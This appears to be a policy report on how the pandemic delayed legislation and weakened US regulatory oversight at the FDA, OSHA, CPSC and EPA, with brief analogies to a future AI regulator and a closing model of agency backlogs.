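The number of federal laws is similarly ambiguous evidence of the pandemic's effect. Congress enacted 442 public laws in its 2017–18 term, 344 in 2019–20 and 362 in 2021–22. The drop in 2019–20 coincided with both the pandemic and the start of divided control of Congress. Two-year totals also don't show the delay to ordinary business within 2020.

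### Why particular bills stalled

Tracing individual bills can separate the effects of the pandemic from those of political deadlock better than totals can. The pandemic clearly delayed Britain's Environment Bill. The government had a majority of about 80 seats, so it did not need opposition votes. A House of Commons committee had just begun to examine the bill line by line in March 2020 when the pandemic halted its work, which did not resume until November. Ministers postponed the remaining stages again in January 2021, and the bill became law in November 2021.

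The delay mattered because the bill created the Office for Environmental Protection to check whether public authorities obeyed environmental law. European Union institutions had done this until the end of 2020, but the new office did not receive its main powers until January 2022, so there were only interim arrangements for about a year. A similar delay to an AI law could leave a regulator without powers when it most needed them.

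US federal privacy legislation stalled for different reasons. In late 2019 the Senate Commerce Committee's leading Democrat, Maria Cantwell, and leading Republican, Roger Wicker, put forward rival proposals. They disagreed about whether a federal law should override stronger state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue companies that broke it. Neither proposal passed. In July 2022 a House committee approved a compromise, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached the House floor. California politicians objected that it would weaken their state's protections, and Cantwell opposed it in the Senate.

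Partisan and regional deadlock explains the privacy bill's failure better than the pandemic does. The same disagreements existed before the virus arrived, and another attempt failed in 2024, after the emergency had ended. Negotiators may have lost some months to the pandemic in 2020, but attributing the bill's failure to it would overstate crowding out.

A third bill, the No Surprises Act, benefited from the crisis. In 2019 both parties wanted to stop surprise medical bills, which patients receive from out-of-network doctors they did not choose. Congressional committees could not agree on how insurers and doctors should settle payment, and a deal collapsed that December. A year later Congress passed the act in a package that also contained about $900 billion in pandemic relief. This was a policy window of the kind Kingdon described, because the proposal was already well developed and concerned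 health care.

### Whether attention helped public health

Even public health bills, which might have been expected to benefit from the attention to COVID-19, mostly did not pass in American states. *Learning from Crisis*, by Anderson, Albright and colleagues, examined COVID-19 legislation in all 50 states from 2020 to 2022. State legislators introduced 373 public health bills and enacted or adopted 68 of them, or 18%.

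That percentage is not low in itself, since only about 8% of the bills introduced in New York's 2019–20 session passed both houses. Anderson and colleagues have no figure for public health bills before the pandemic, so their data cannot show whether attention made such bills more likely to pass.

Only a handful of the 68 tried to improve the response to future outbreaks, for example by commissioning studies or requiring the publication of case data. Anderson and colleagues judge that others left the states less prepared. Indiana banned government bodies from issuing or requiring "immunization passports", South Carolina banned state and local vaccination requirements, and several states limited their governors' emergency powers. Supporters would say these laws protected individual freedom and restored the legislature's authority. Much of the other COVID-19 legislation just passed on federal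 money.

Anderson and colleagues found no clear relation between how active a state's legislature was and the state's hospitalisation rate or case count, but among the most active states, activity rose with Joe Biden's share of the 2020 presidential vote. Legislatures enacted 23 of the 50 bills with sponsors from both parties (46%), compared with 40 of the 307 with sponsors from only one party (13%). No state with a divided legislature enacted a public health bill, but very few legislatures were divided, so this is weak evidence about the effect of divided control.

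The success of bipartisan bills suggests that legislators' agreement was scarcer than their attention. It doesn't prove that cooperation caused the bills to pass, since uncontroversial bills attract sponsors from both parties more easily. The pandemic put public health at the top of the agenda, but it also gave opponents of public health powers a reason to organise, and some of the limits they won could restrict governors in a later pandemic.

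## Regulatory staff moved to pandemic work

A regulator can keep applying existing law while the legislature is closed if it has enough staff. The medical device centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had delays during the pandemic, mainly because the crisis created extra work and diverted its staff. The centre has nearly 2,000 employees and decides whether companies may sell products ranging from blood tests to pacemakers. Infection risk and travel limits explain little of the delays, because the centre's reviewers mostly judge written applications and could do so from home, whereas the FDA's inspectors had to travel to drug factories.

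### Emergency use authorisation

In ordinary times, a company that wants to sell a high-risk device has to give the FDA scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. For most lower-risk devices that need a review, the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Before applying, a company can ask the FDA for advice, for example on how to design a trial.

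In a declared emergency, the FDA can instead grant an emergency use authorisation, which temporarily allows a product that has not been through the normal process. The evidence only has to suggest that the product may be effective, as long as its likely benefits outweigh its risks and no adequate approved alternative is available. There were no approved tests for the new coronavirus, so test makers applied for emergency authorisations. COVID-19 was the sixth public health emergency in which the FDA used this power, according to G2 Intelligence's *Management Expert Report Cites Weaknesses in Agency’s EUA Processes*.

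A lower standard of evidence shortens a review, but someone still has to do it. The people best qualified to review coronavirus tests were those who already reviewed tests for other diseases.

The FDA also encouraged developers to apply. It sent out its first template for an emergency request on 22 January 2020, and almost 100 developers had one by the end of February, according to Stephen Hahn, then the agency's commissioner, in *A Closer Look at the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health*. The agency kept changing its policy between January and May 2020 to make more tests available, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), a review by the health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General. The FDA chose to accept every request, and as Roy reported for Reuters, it received a record number, many of them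 poor and from developers with little experience of its procedures. Some of the workload therefore came from the FDA's own policy. Stricter screening would have reduced its reviewers' workload, but it might also have kept out useful tests when the country was short of them.

### The surge of 2020

The centre received over 17,000 ordinary files in 2020, including requests for early advice, and over 5,500 emergency requests, according to *A Year Into the Pandemic*, by Jeff Shuren, who directed the centre, and William Maisel, who ran its product reviews. The total was 38% higher than before, which implies an earlier level of about 16,300 files. Emergency requests therefore account for roughly nine-tenths of the increase.

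More than half of the centre's staff and managers worked directly on the COVID-19 response, and many others took on more routine work to free them up. Managers moved reviewers from quieter product areas to busier ones. Shuren (2022), in *FDA User Fee Reauthorization*, told Congress that the centre could not fund emergency reviews from the fees companies pay for ordinary ones. Congress provided extra money, which the centre spent on contractors and temporary staff.

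The centre lost less than half its capacity for other work, because the figure counts everyone who was directly involved, whether for a week or a year, and Hahn wrote that they did this in addition to their existing duties. The number of hours moved to pandemic work would be a better measure. But the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, which assessed the emergency reviews, found that the centre had trouble quantifying how it had reallocated its staff, even though nearly all of them had to report how they spent their time. The FDA accepted the consultancy's recommendation to draw up a plan for allocating and tracking staff in future health emergencies.

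### What the centre put off

The centre prioritised work by its likely benefit to public health, and early advice on diagnostic tests was cut back most. By April 2021, reviewers could answer requests for this advice only if the test concerned COVID-19, helped doctors choose a drug for a patient, was being put forward for the FDA's "breakthrough" status for promising devices, or would otherwise have a significant effect on public health. The centre said it would decline all other requests for the rest of the year.

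The FDA had also paused reviews of some applications to sell tests unrelated to COVID-19. It had resumed them by June 2021, according to Shuren and Maisel in *Looking Ahead to 2022 as FDA’s CDRH Manages a Sustained Increase*.

The teams responsible for protective equipment, ventilators and general hospital equipment kept giving advice, but expected it to take 120 days instead of the usual 70. In the 2021 fiscal year (October 2020 to September 2021), the protective equipment teams received more than 400 ordinary applications, six times the pre-pandemic level. Most other product areas kept roughly to their normal timetables.

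Refusing to give early advice does less visible harm than refusing to decide an application, because the product is not yet ready to sell. But advice is most useful for unfamiliar products, whose makers may not know what evidence the regulator will want. Without it, a company can run the wrong trial and find out a year or two later. The same could happen to a company developing a new kind of AI system if a regulator had to approve the system before release.

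The FDA's published goals did little to reveal the problem, because its goal for early advice was a fixed number of on-time replies, not a percentage. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments* shows that the agency met its 2022 goal of 1,950 by sending 2,285 replies on time. About 700 other replies were late, and the on-time share was 76%, down from 88% in 2020. These percentages overstate the FDA's performance because they leave out requests that it closed without giving any advice.

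### Decisions with deadlines

The FDA tried harder to protect its decisions on applications. Device companies pay fees under a five-year agreement, and in return the FDA promises to handle a given share of their applications within a set time. It publishes the results every quarter. The table shows final or nearly final results by the fiscal year in which companies applied. The figures for high-risk devices exclude those that went to an outside advisory committee. "Routine devices" are those that companies present as equivalent to an existing product.

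| Fiscal year | Review goals met | High-risk devices decided on time (target 90%) | Average time to decide on routine devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | At least 15 of 17 | About 90% | 128 days |
| 2020 | 12 of 16 | 93% | 139 days |
| 2021 | 4 of 13 | 74% | 141 days |
| 2022 | 5 to 7 of 16 | At most 87% | Not yet available |

The number of missed goals makes the decline look worse than it was. The FDA decided 89% of routine applications on time in 2021, which counted as a missed goal because the target was 95%. By contrast, most companies seeking early advice on a test unrelated to COVID-19 got none. Applications for high-risk devices also fared worse than routine ones, with 61 awaiting a decision at the end of the 2021 fiscal year, the most since 2011, according to MedTech Dive.

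This protection largely failed for diagnostic tests, where the extra work was concentrated. Companies can file a combined application to sell a test and to let sites such as doctors' offices use it. The FDA decided only one of the 14 such applications from 2021 and 2022 on time.

FDA told Congress in its *FY 2021 MDUFA Performance Report* that it missed these goals because it had put COVID-19 work first. The agency had an obvious interest in blaming the pandemic, and other pressures were growing. Shuren testified that the average routine application had grown from about 1,000 pages to 2,000 by 2021, and that the fee agreement had assumed far fewer requests for advice than the centre received. Some targets also became stricter each year.

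The average times in the table are an imperfect measure of the FDA's own delays because they include the time companies took to answer questions, and the FDA gave companies longer to reply during the pandemic. Routine decisions had also slowed slightly in 2019, mostly because companies took longer. The figures for high-risk devices are better evidence because they count only the days when the FDA had the application, and the target stayed at 90%. Their sharp fall in 2021 is hard to explain without the pandemic.

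### Planning and the agreement with Congress

Shuren said in 2021 that the pandemic workload had also delayed the centre's policy documents, but that they were by then "back on track" (MedTech Dive, 2021). The centre continued some of its planning during the pandemic. It opened a Digital Health Center of Excellence in September 2020 and in January 2021 published an action plan for software that uses machine learning.

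A more important delay was to the fee agreement itself. The FDA had to negotiate a new one with the device industry and send it to Congress by 15 January 2022. The agreement would provide about $1.8 billion over five years, and without it the FDA would have had to start laying off staff after September. Congress received the draft in late March, more than two months after the deadline, and members had about a week to read it before a hearing.

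The FDA also stopped publishing minutes of the negotiations. It had released none for any meeting after June 2021, although Shuren estimated that the two sides had met more than a dozen times (Al-Faruque, 2022, *Shuren apologizes for MDUFA delay, says FDA will start closing the spigot*). Shuren told the hearing that the negotiators had put reaching a deal ahead of the minutes, and that both sides had needed more time because of COVID-19. They had also argued over a new advisory programme, so the pandemic may not explain the whole delay. Congress was left with less time and less information to check an agency it was about to fund.

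The missed January deadline was set by law, so a legal deadline was not enough to protect a task. The FDA also has a legal deadline of 60 days to answer companies that ask which rules apply to a device, but it met this deadline for only 36% of requests in 2019, before the pandemic, and 25% in 2021. It better protected decisions that were subject to targets negotiated with companies, with regular public results. This scrutiny probably made those decisions harder to postpone, although most companies also care more about decisions than advice.

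Some safety work held up well too. When the FDA orders a company to monitor a device already on sale, the agency has 60 days to respond to the company's plan. It met this limit for 6 of 11 plans in 2019 and 25 of 29 in 2021. By its own account, the agency also promptly reviewed more than two million reports of possible harm from devices.

Regulators therefore cut back in a rough order, starting with early advice and planning and then ordinary decisions, while protecting emergency requests throughout. The dates are not precise enough to show whether advice or planning was cut first. This suggests that an AI regulator under pressure might keep handling current cases but put off guidance on new kinds of system, even if the guidance mattered more.

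### Reviewers with less pandemic work

Other parts of the FDA are a useful comparison because they made the same switch to remote work. In the programme that reviews prescription drugs, workload rose by 17% in the 2020 fiscal year and requests for formal meetings rose by 24%, according to FDA's *FY 2020 PDUFA Performance Report*. The total volume of device files rose by 31% in the same year.

The drug programme coped much better. The FDA (2022) reported that, in its final results for 2020, the programme met 10 of its 12 review goals for applications. According to Endpoints News' *In quest to meet user fee goals, FDA's performance continues downward trend*, the FDA handled 98% and 94% of new drug applications on time in two quarters of 2020, and 93% in each of two quarters of 2021. This decline was small compared with the fall for high-risk devices. The FDA's *FY 2021 AGDUFA Performance Report*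 shows that reviewers of generic drugs for animals exceeded all their goals for 2020.

The programmes have different goals and budgets, so their percentages are not strictly comparable. But if remote work or general disruption had been the main problem, drug reviewers should have struggled about as much as device reviewers. More likely, the pandemic most disrupted the programmes whose reviewers had skills useful for fighting it. Few people who test AI models could review a coronavirus test, so a pandemic might take fewer of them away from their work. The exceptions would be biology experts, whom a government might want for the response to an engineered pandemic.

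### A record year for new devices

In 2020, the year of the surge, the device centre authorised a record number of novel devices. This is the best evidence that the pandemic did not overwhelm it. Reviewers finished a lot of ordinary work, partly by working nights and weekends.

The record is less reassuring about the work the centre put off. Developing a novel device can take years, so many of the companies that succeeded in 2020 had probably sought advice before the pandemic. Any harm from refusing advice in 2021 would show up later, as products that arrived late or not at all. The number of novel devices fell in 2021, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, though Shuren called the total of 103 an incredible achievement.

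Applications for high-risk devices and major changes to them fell more, from 79 in the 2021 fiscal year to 47 in 2022, then recovered to 76 in 2023. Companies had less evidence to submit because the pandemic made it harder to enrol patients in trials and slowed laboratory testing, so the drop cannot be blamed on missing advice alone.

### The return to normal

The centre reopened in stages. From January 2022, it again accepted requests for advice on novel or high-risk diagnostic tests, and from 1 June 2022 it accepted all of them, though it warned that replies would be slow at first, according to Shuren and Maisel's *FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health's Continued Efforts*. About three and a half years into the pandemic, Shuren and Maisel wrote in *Emerging From the Pandemic* that all new applications had been on normal timelines for almost a year, which means normal service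 returned around the autumn of 2022, some two and a half years after the first surge. In the 2023 fiscal year, the FDA sent 99% of its early advice on time.

The recovery began well before the emergency ended. Emergency files fell from over 5,500 in 2020 to about 2,200 in the 2021 fiscal year, though the centre was still receiving nearly 120 a month in mid-2022, mostly for tests. The office that reviewed tests had hired more people, and temporary staff freed some experienced reviewers to return to ordinary applications.

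The review times do not reflect the strain that long hours put on staff. Shuren warned in 2021 that the pace was unsustainable and that exhausted staff might leave. A year later he told Congress that many were burning out, but that working from home had helped the centre keep people and recruitment was better than ever. The centre could also ask Congress for money and hire from an established medical device industry. A small agency that depended on a few specialists might find it much harder to recover if they left.

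## Inspections halted and enforcement relaxed

The FDA's device reviewers could judge applications from home, but most inspectors have to visit a workplace, port or factory. In the spring of 2020, several American agencies kept their inspectors away from these places. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also told companies it would overlook certain missed tests and reports. Keeping inspectors at home is access loss, and overlooking violations is enforcement relaxation. An agency can do either even when its leaders aren't too busy.

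### Fewer visits to workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for the safety of about 130 million workers in the United States. Between 1 February and 26 October 2020 it carried out 13,010 inspections, about half the 26,174 it carried out in the same months of 2019. Complaints rose by 15%, from 20,391 to 23,447. These figures come from the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021), an audit of how OSHA handled the pandemic.

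OSHA officials told the auditors that they had suspended most planned visits to hazardous industries to avoid spreading the virus. Inspectors switched mostly to telephone calls, video and email. The totals include these remote inspections, so in-person visits must have fallen by more than half. The exact drop is hard to determine because OSHA did not record which inspections were remote until the auditors raised the issue.

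OSHA handled many complaints without an inspection. In such cases, its staff call the employer, describe the alleged hazard and follow up in writing. By late October, the agency had received 11,041 complaints and referrals about COVID-19, which led to only 451 inspections, or 4% of that number. It carried out another 682 inspections after deaths.

The auditors' main worry was that hazards would last longer. In an earlier audit, they found that employers fixed about a third of cited hazards during the inspection or within 24 hours of it. The other citations took three months to issue on average, and employers fixed those hazards an average of 86 days after the inspection. An on-site inspection can therefore get a hazard fixed long before any penalty arrives, and a telephone call may not have the same effect. But the auditors inferred this risk from how inspections normally work and did not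 measure whether more workers were hurt.

Some states enforced more under similar conditions. In 22 states and territories, local agencies enforce workplace safety law for private employers instead of OSHA. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that state programmes had cited 1,679 violations from 756 inspections related to COVID-19, while OSHA had cited 295 from 176. Michigan, California and Washington accounted for 71% of the states' total. OSHA had not finished about two-thirds of its COVID-19 inspections, so its figure would probably have risen later. Even so, the gap suggests that infection risk did not fully determine how much an agency could enforce.

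OSHA could also have issued an emergency temporary standard, a binding rule that takes effect immediately, but it chose not to. It had not issued one since 1983. In March 2020 a senior official argued that writing a rule during the emergency would be counterproductive because the paperwork would distract health-care employers from responding to the virus. OSHA instead published guidance, which employers could ignore. Its inspectors had to rely on older standards or on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, and by late October they had cited only three employers under that duty.

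Virginia, Michigan, Oregon and California adopted emergency standards of their own. Only Virginia's was in force before October, so the new standards explain little of the gap in violations. California may have had an advantage because it had already adopted a standard on airborne diseases in 2009.

### Fewer checks on imported goods

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates more than 10,000 types of product, from toys to generators. Before the pandemic, its investigators examined shipments alongside customs officers at 18 of the 328 US ports of entry. On 12 March 2020, managers told port staff to stay on site. On 16 March, the commission ordered all its employees to work remotely from the next day, citing health risks and a lack of protective equipment.

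The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the six months of remote work with the same months of 2019. The table's figures come from GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2022), except those in the last row, which are derived from the other two rows.

| March to August | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations of shipments | 4,537 | 850 | −81% |
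| Violations found | 1,413 | 187 | −87% |
| Violations per 100 examinations | 31 | 22 | −29% |

The number of violations found fell mostly because there were fewer examinations. At the 2019 rate of violations per examination, 850 examinations would have found about 265 violations. The commission found 187, so the lower rate explains only about 78 of the total decline of 1,226.

An agency that has to cut back inspections would ideally drop the shipments least likely to break the rules, which would raise the rate of violations it finds. The CPSC's rate fell because its investigators instead chose products they could judge from a photograph or video. They were limited to six kinds: all-terrain vehicles, bicycle helmets, children's clothing, lighters, generators and hairdryers. In April these made up about 5% of the value of the imports the commission would normally have targeted.

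The gap in toy inspections was serious because finding lead in a toy requires a physical test. In a category that includes dolls and tricycles, examinations fell by 91% while the value of imports fell by 8%.

Some of the drop in the violation rate was less worrying. The commission stopped checking tracking labels and safety certificates on children's products, to avoid burdening customs officers with administrative violations. Faults in these labels and certificates had made up more than a third of the violation notices it sent between 2016 and 2019. But violations involving lead or phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic) also fell, by 79%, slightly less than violations as a whole. The rate may therefore have fallen both because investigators stopped looking for paperwork faults and because they missed dangerous goods, which gives little reason to think that imports became safer.

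Imports recovered much sooner than examinations. The value of goods the commission usually targets was only 3.6% lower between March and August 2020 than a year earlier, and by July it was back above its 2019 level. Monthly examinations did not return to normal until early 2021, so for roughly half a year a normal volume of goods entered the country with far fewer checks than usual.

The loss also varied greatly among the three ports GAO looked at. Examinations fell from 149 to 116 at an East Coast airport, from 891 to 199 at a West Coast seaport, and from 121 to zero at a port on the south-western border. The remote method depended on customs officers to send pictures, and at the border port those officers were busy looking for illegal drugs. Few of the six products came through that port anyway.

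Customs officers, agricultural inspectors and the FDA's port staff stayed at the ports throughout, even though the FDA had postponed most of its inspections of drug factories abroad. All three agencies had classed import checks as essential in their continuity plans. The CPSC's loss of access to the ports was therefore partly its own decision. Its investigators began to return in September 2020, shortly after it started supplying them with masks and gloves, so better preparation might have shortened their absence considerably.

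### What the EPA excused

Much of environmental enforcement relies on companies to test their own emissions and report the results. On 26 March 2020 Susan Bodine, the EPA's head of enforcement, announced a temporary policy on these duties in a memorandum (Bodine, 2020, *COVID-19 Implications for EPA's Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program*). According to a summary with the same title by a trade group, the American Coatings Association (2020), the policy excused companies from routine monitoring, equipment integrity tests, sampling, laboratory analysis, training, reporting and certification. A company qualified only if it had documents to support its claim that COVID-19 had kept it from meeting these duties, and if the EPA agreed.

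The policy applied retroactively from 13 March. It mostly concerned tests and paperwork, but the memorandum also suggested that the EPA might not seek penalties when the pandemic caused companies to exceed their pollution limits (Kathiann Kowalski, *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*). The policy did not cover imports, and the EPA said it was especially concerned about pesticides sold with claims about COVID-19. At the end of June, the agency announced that the policy would not apply to anything that happened after 31 August (Bergeson & Campbell, *EPA's Temporary Enforcement Policy Will End August 31*, 2020).

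Companies had some good reasons to ask for relief, since their staff could fall ill and the people who test smokestacks might be unable to travel. Six days before the announcement, the head of the American Petroleum Institute wrote to President Trump to ask for an exemption from routine reporting and monitoring, according to Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID*. Nine states and several environmental groups sued, arguing that the policy was too broad and in effect let polluters decide whether to comply.

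Industrial facilities carried out 40% fewer smokestack emission tests in March and April 2020 than in the same months of 2019. More than 16,500 facilities failed to submit water quality reports due in those two months, and only 325 told the EPA that they would be unable to. The policy can't account for all of this, since it did not exist for most of March and some tests would have been impossible anyway. Three periods in the previous 20 years had also been worse for missing water reports.

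State regulators also relaxed oversight. Grist cites an Associated Press count of more than 3,000 waivers from state environmental rules. It also found that Pennsylvania's regulator carried out 37% fewer inspections after the state's shutdown. *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability* describes how Alberta, Canada, suspended many monitoring requirements for oil and gas companies. South Africa's environment minister went well beyond relaxing enforcement and permanently weakened the rules, publishing air pollution standards half as strict as the old ones on the first day of the national lockdown.

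The EPA denied that it had stopped enforcing the law. In a letter of 13 May to New York's attorney general, EPA (2020) complained of "inaccurate characterizations" of its policy. A spokesperson told Grist that the agency had opened more than 100 criminal and 460 civil cases between mid-March and the end of July. These numbers show that enforcement continued, but we can't tell whether it had slowed without figures for the same months of 2019.

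### Whether the policy cost lives

A missed test does no harm if the factory is complying anyway. The best-known attempt to find out whether harm followed is Persico and Johnson's *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic* (2020). They reasoned that if the policy led factories to pollute more, pollution should have risen most in the counties with the most factories.

The study used the Toxics Release Inventory, an EPA database of about 21,800 sites that release toxic chemicals, to compare the 650 counties with at least six such sites to the 1,456 counties with between one and five. It estimated the policy's effect using difference in differences, which takes the change in pollution from before 26 March to after it in the first group and subtracts the change in the second. This cancels out anything that altered pollution equally in both groups.

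In the published version, *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, pollution rose by 11.8% in counties with many sites compared with those with few. The paper links this rise to 53% more COVID-19 cases and 10.6% more deaths. Earlier versions of the study gave very different figures for the disease:

| Version | Extra pollution | Extra cases | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
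| May 2020 | 12% | 121% | 125% |
| July 2020 | 13% | 39% | 19% |
| Published | 11.8% | 53% | 10.6% |

The May figures for cases and deaths are converted from the logarithmic estimates in Persico and Johnson's main model. With a different type of regression in the same paper, the estimate was only about 12% more deaths. The July figures are as Kowalski reported them. Estimates often change as researchers add data and controls, but the pollution estimate barely changed while the estimate for deaths fell by more than 90%.

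The pollution estimate has reasonable support. Persico and Johnson found no similar divergence between the two groups of counties in March of 2017, 2018 or 2019. Counties where pollution rose also had more facilities that the EPA had previously marked as high-priority violators. A journal rejected the first version of the paper because reviewers thought sick workers, rather than leniency, might explain the pollution. Persico responded by removing every county that had reported COVID-19 cases before the policy began, and the increase in pollution was about the same.

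This does not rule out every other explanation. Companies could have been short of contractors or supplies even in places the virus had not reached. Many states also issued stay-at-home orders at about the same time, which may have affected industrial counties differently from rural ones, although Persico and Johnson controlled for these orders and for how far people travelled. Their estimate is also relative, so it would be positive even if pollution had fallen everywhere but by less in industrial counties.

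The estimates for cases and deaths are much weaker, partly because they rest on so little data from before the policy. Difference in differences assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the policy, and researchers usually check this by comparing the groups over a long period beforehand. The COVID-19 data in the May version began on 22 March, four days before the announcement, and its main check on deaths covered only two days before and six days after. A few days is far too short to establish a trend at the start of an epidemic.

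The groups also differed in ways that affect how a virus spreads. Counties with many industrial sites had more than seven times the population of the others and averaged about 1,265 people per square mile, compared with 268. The method removes constant differences between counties, but not differences in how fast an outbreak grows. Suppose daily cases would have risen from 10 to 80 in a city and from 10 to 40 in a rural county, whatever the EPA did. The estimate would still be that the policy had doubled the city's cases.

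Persico and Johnson tried to deal with this by comparing industrial counties only with densely populated ones, and by dropping Manhattan or the most crowded industrial counties from the sample. The effects remained large. But only 80 of the comparison counties were dense enough for the first check, and they averaged more than five times as many deaths as the industrial counties, so they were probably at a different stage of the epidemic.

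Deaths also rose too soon for extra infections to have caused them. They began to rise substantially six days after the announcement, but people who died of COVID-19 had usually caught it at least two weeks earlier. Persico's explanation was that pollution made existing cases worse, which is possible because dirty air harms people with lung disease within days. Worse symptoms might also have led more infected people to get tested, but this seems unlikely to have raised confirmed cases by half.

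To check the size of the effect, we can compare it with the estimate in Austin et al. (2020). They used daily changes in wind direction, which shift pollution for reasons unrelated to the virus or the EPA, and found that one extra microgram of fine particles per cubic metre of air increased confirmed cases by roughly 2%. Persico and Johnson's counties had about 0.8 micrograms more, which on this estimate would mean 1.6% more cases rather than 53%. Because infections multiply over time, a month of dirtier air could have a larger effect than a single day, but that would not plausibly explain a thirtyfold difference.

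The estimate for deaths is less extreme. Grist mentions Harvard research that linked each extra microgram to an 8% higher death rate from COVID-19, which would imply nearly 7% more deaths in the industrial counties. But that figure was for counties with persistently poor air, so a few weeks of extra pollution should have had a smaller effect.

An EPA spokesperson said the study offered "no support" for the claim that the policy had increased pollution. Andrew Wheeler, who ran the agency, told Kowalski that he had not read the study and described the changes as procedural. Persico conceded that Wheeler might be partly right that companies' pollution limits had not changed. But the EPA learns of most violations from companies' own reports, and Persico argued that a company with no reason to report on time might also take longer to notice and fix a fault.

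The policy may well have led some factories to pollute more, and if it did, the extra pollution probably caused some additional deaths. The published figures for cases and deaths are too unreliable to measure the harm from relaxed enforcement.

### Power plants without inspectors

Better evidence that companies take advantage of weaker oversight comes from before the pandemic. The US government partly shut down on 22 December 2018, when Congress and the president could not agree on funding. The EPA had enough money for another week, then put about 95% of its employees on unpaid leave for 30 days, including nearly all of its almost 600 pollution inspectors. *Monitoring and Enforcement and Environmental Compliance* (Zhang, Li and Khanna, 2025) examines what coal-fired power plants did during that leave.

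In an earlier draft, *Firm Behavior under Unanticipated Change in Regulation* (2020), they described the choice facing a plant as a trade-off between two costs. The plant chooses a level of effort *x* to minimise

(1 − *p*(*x*)) · *m* · *f* + *g*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the chance that it complies with the rules, *m* is the chance of an inspection, *f* is the fine and *g*(*x*) is the cost of the effort. If inspections become less likely, effort is worth less to the plant.

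Suppose a plant can save $5,000 a month by switching off a filter, but doing so makes a violation 50 percentage points more likely, and the fine is $100,000. With a one-in-five chance of an inspection each month, switching off the filter adds $10,000 in expected fines, so the plant leaves it on. If the chance falls to one in fifty, switching it off adds only $1,000, so the plant saves money by doing it.

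Zhang and colleagues could test this because the EPA monitored different pollutants in different ways. Smokestack sensors measure sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides continuously and send the data to the EPA automatically, and they kept working during the shutdown. Checks on particles such as soot required people to visit plants and collect samples by hand. If plants were responding to the lack of inspectors, emissions of particles should have increased, but emissions of the two gases should not.

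The researchers compared NASA satellite readings of haze within three kilometres of 204 plants with readings for the same dates in the previous five years. Haze was about 15% to 20% above its expected level while the inspectors were away, and it returned to normal when they came back. The researchers detected no increase in either gas.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for innocent explanations. The difference remained after they accounted for the weather and higher electricity output. They found no sign in carbon dioxide emissions that plants had switched to dirtier coal, and no sign that plants had started using less efficient boilers. They concluded that plants had turned down or switched off the devices that remove particles from their smoke, which cost money to run.

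The increase was also concentrated in counties that met national air quality standards, as Zhang explained in Resources for the Future's *Pumping Up Pollution during Government Shutdowns*. Plants changed little in counties that failed the standards, where state and local rules are often stricter. State and local inspectors kept working during the shutdown, and their presence probably discouraged cheating in those counties.

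Clouds and snow often block satellite readings in winter, so the study had only about a fifth as many observations for haze as for the gases. The shutdown also affected every plant at once, so the researchers had no unaffected plants to compare them with in the same winter. But another national event could explain the results only if it raised particles, left both gases unchanged, and began and ended with the inspectors' absence. The study's design is much stronger than that of the comparison of counties in 2020.

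During the 2018 shutdown, the EPA withdrew its inspectors but did not promise leniency, whereas during the pandemic in 2020 it kept its staff and announced that it would excuse some missed tests. In the model, the 2020 policy reduced *f* for a company that skipped a test, and each skipped test made it less likely that anyone would discover excess pollution. The shutdown and the policy should both push companies in the same direction, although only the shutdown study shows convincingly that companies responded.

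Its most useful lesson for AI may be about the two gases. Plants kept these under control while almost nobody at the EPA was working, presumably because sensors were still recording violations that the agency could punish later. An AI developer that had to send a regulator automatic, tamper-resistant records might be similarly careful while the regulator's staff were busy with a pandemic. A developer that faced only occasional inspections or wrote its own reports could break the rules more easily. The comparison is imperfect, because a sensor can measure sulphur dioxide directly, while no instrument can yet measure whether an AI system is misaligned.

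### How much of this was crowding out

Crowding out seems to explain little of the fall in OSHA's inspections. Inspections related to COVID-19 made up only 9% of its 2020 total, and other inspections fell by about 55%, so COVID-19 inspections did not simply replace the others. Answering thousands of complaints about the virus must have diverted some staff time. If OSHA's counts are comparable, complaints about other hazards also fell by about a third, perhaps because fewer people were at work. But OSHA attributed the drop in visits mainly to the risk of infection.

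The decision not to issue an emergency standard is harder to classify. OSHA did argue that attention would be crowded out, but it meant employers' attention rather than its own staff's. Politics probably mattered too, because President Biden issued an order on worker safety the day after taking office in January 2021, and OSHA soon agreed to reconsider whether a standard was necessary.

The CPSC's inspections fell almost entirely because its inspectors lost access, and poor preparation made this worse. Customs officers at the border port could not help because they were prioritizing illegal drugs, but that was part of their normal work and not a new demand created by the pandemic.

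The EPA's leaders chose this policy deliberately. They had time to write it, defend it in letters and in court, and decide when to end it. Some companies could not carry out their tests, an access loss on their side, but the decision to excuse a broad range of lapses was political. On the day the policy ended, the White House told federal agencies to go easier on companies that made a good-faith effort to comply and to require stronger evidence before imposing fines.

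Even if an AI regulator could test systems remotely, the government could still relax the rules. AI companies could ask to skip safety reports during a pandemic, as the oil industry did in March 2020, and they might have a stronger case if their systems were helping to develop vaccines or run hospitals.

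## Backlogs, recovery and the oversight that kept running

When an agency returns to normal staffing after a crisis, it still has to do the work it missed. Its backlog at the end of a year is

*B*₁ = *B*₀ + *A* − *C*,

where *B*₀ is the backlog at the start of the year, *A* is the new work that falls due and *C* is the work the agency completes. The backlog shrinks only if *C* is larger than *A*. The time it takes to clear is *B*₀ ÷ (*C* − *A*), or the backlog divided by the agency's spare capacity.

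Suppose an agency has to inspect 1,000 factories a year and can manage 1,080. If it misses a whole year, it can clear only 80 of the 1,000 overdue inspections each year, so it needs 12.5 years to catch up. Small changes in staffing make a large difference. With about 7% more capacity, the agency could clear 160 a year and catch up in half the time. If it instead lost a tenth of its capacity, it could do only 972 inspections a year, and the backlog would grow by 28 a year.

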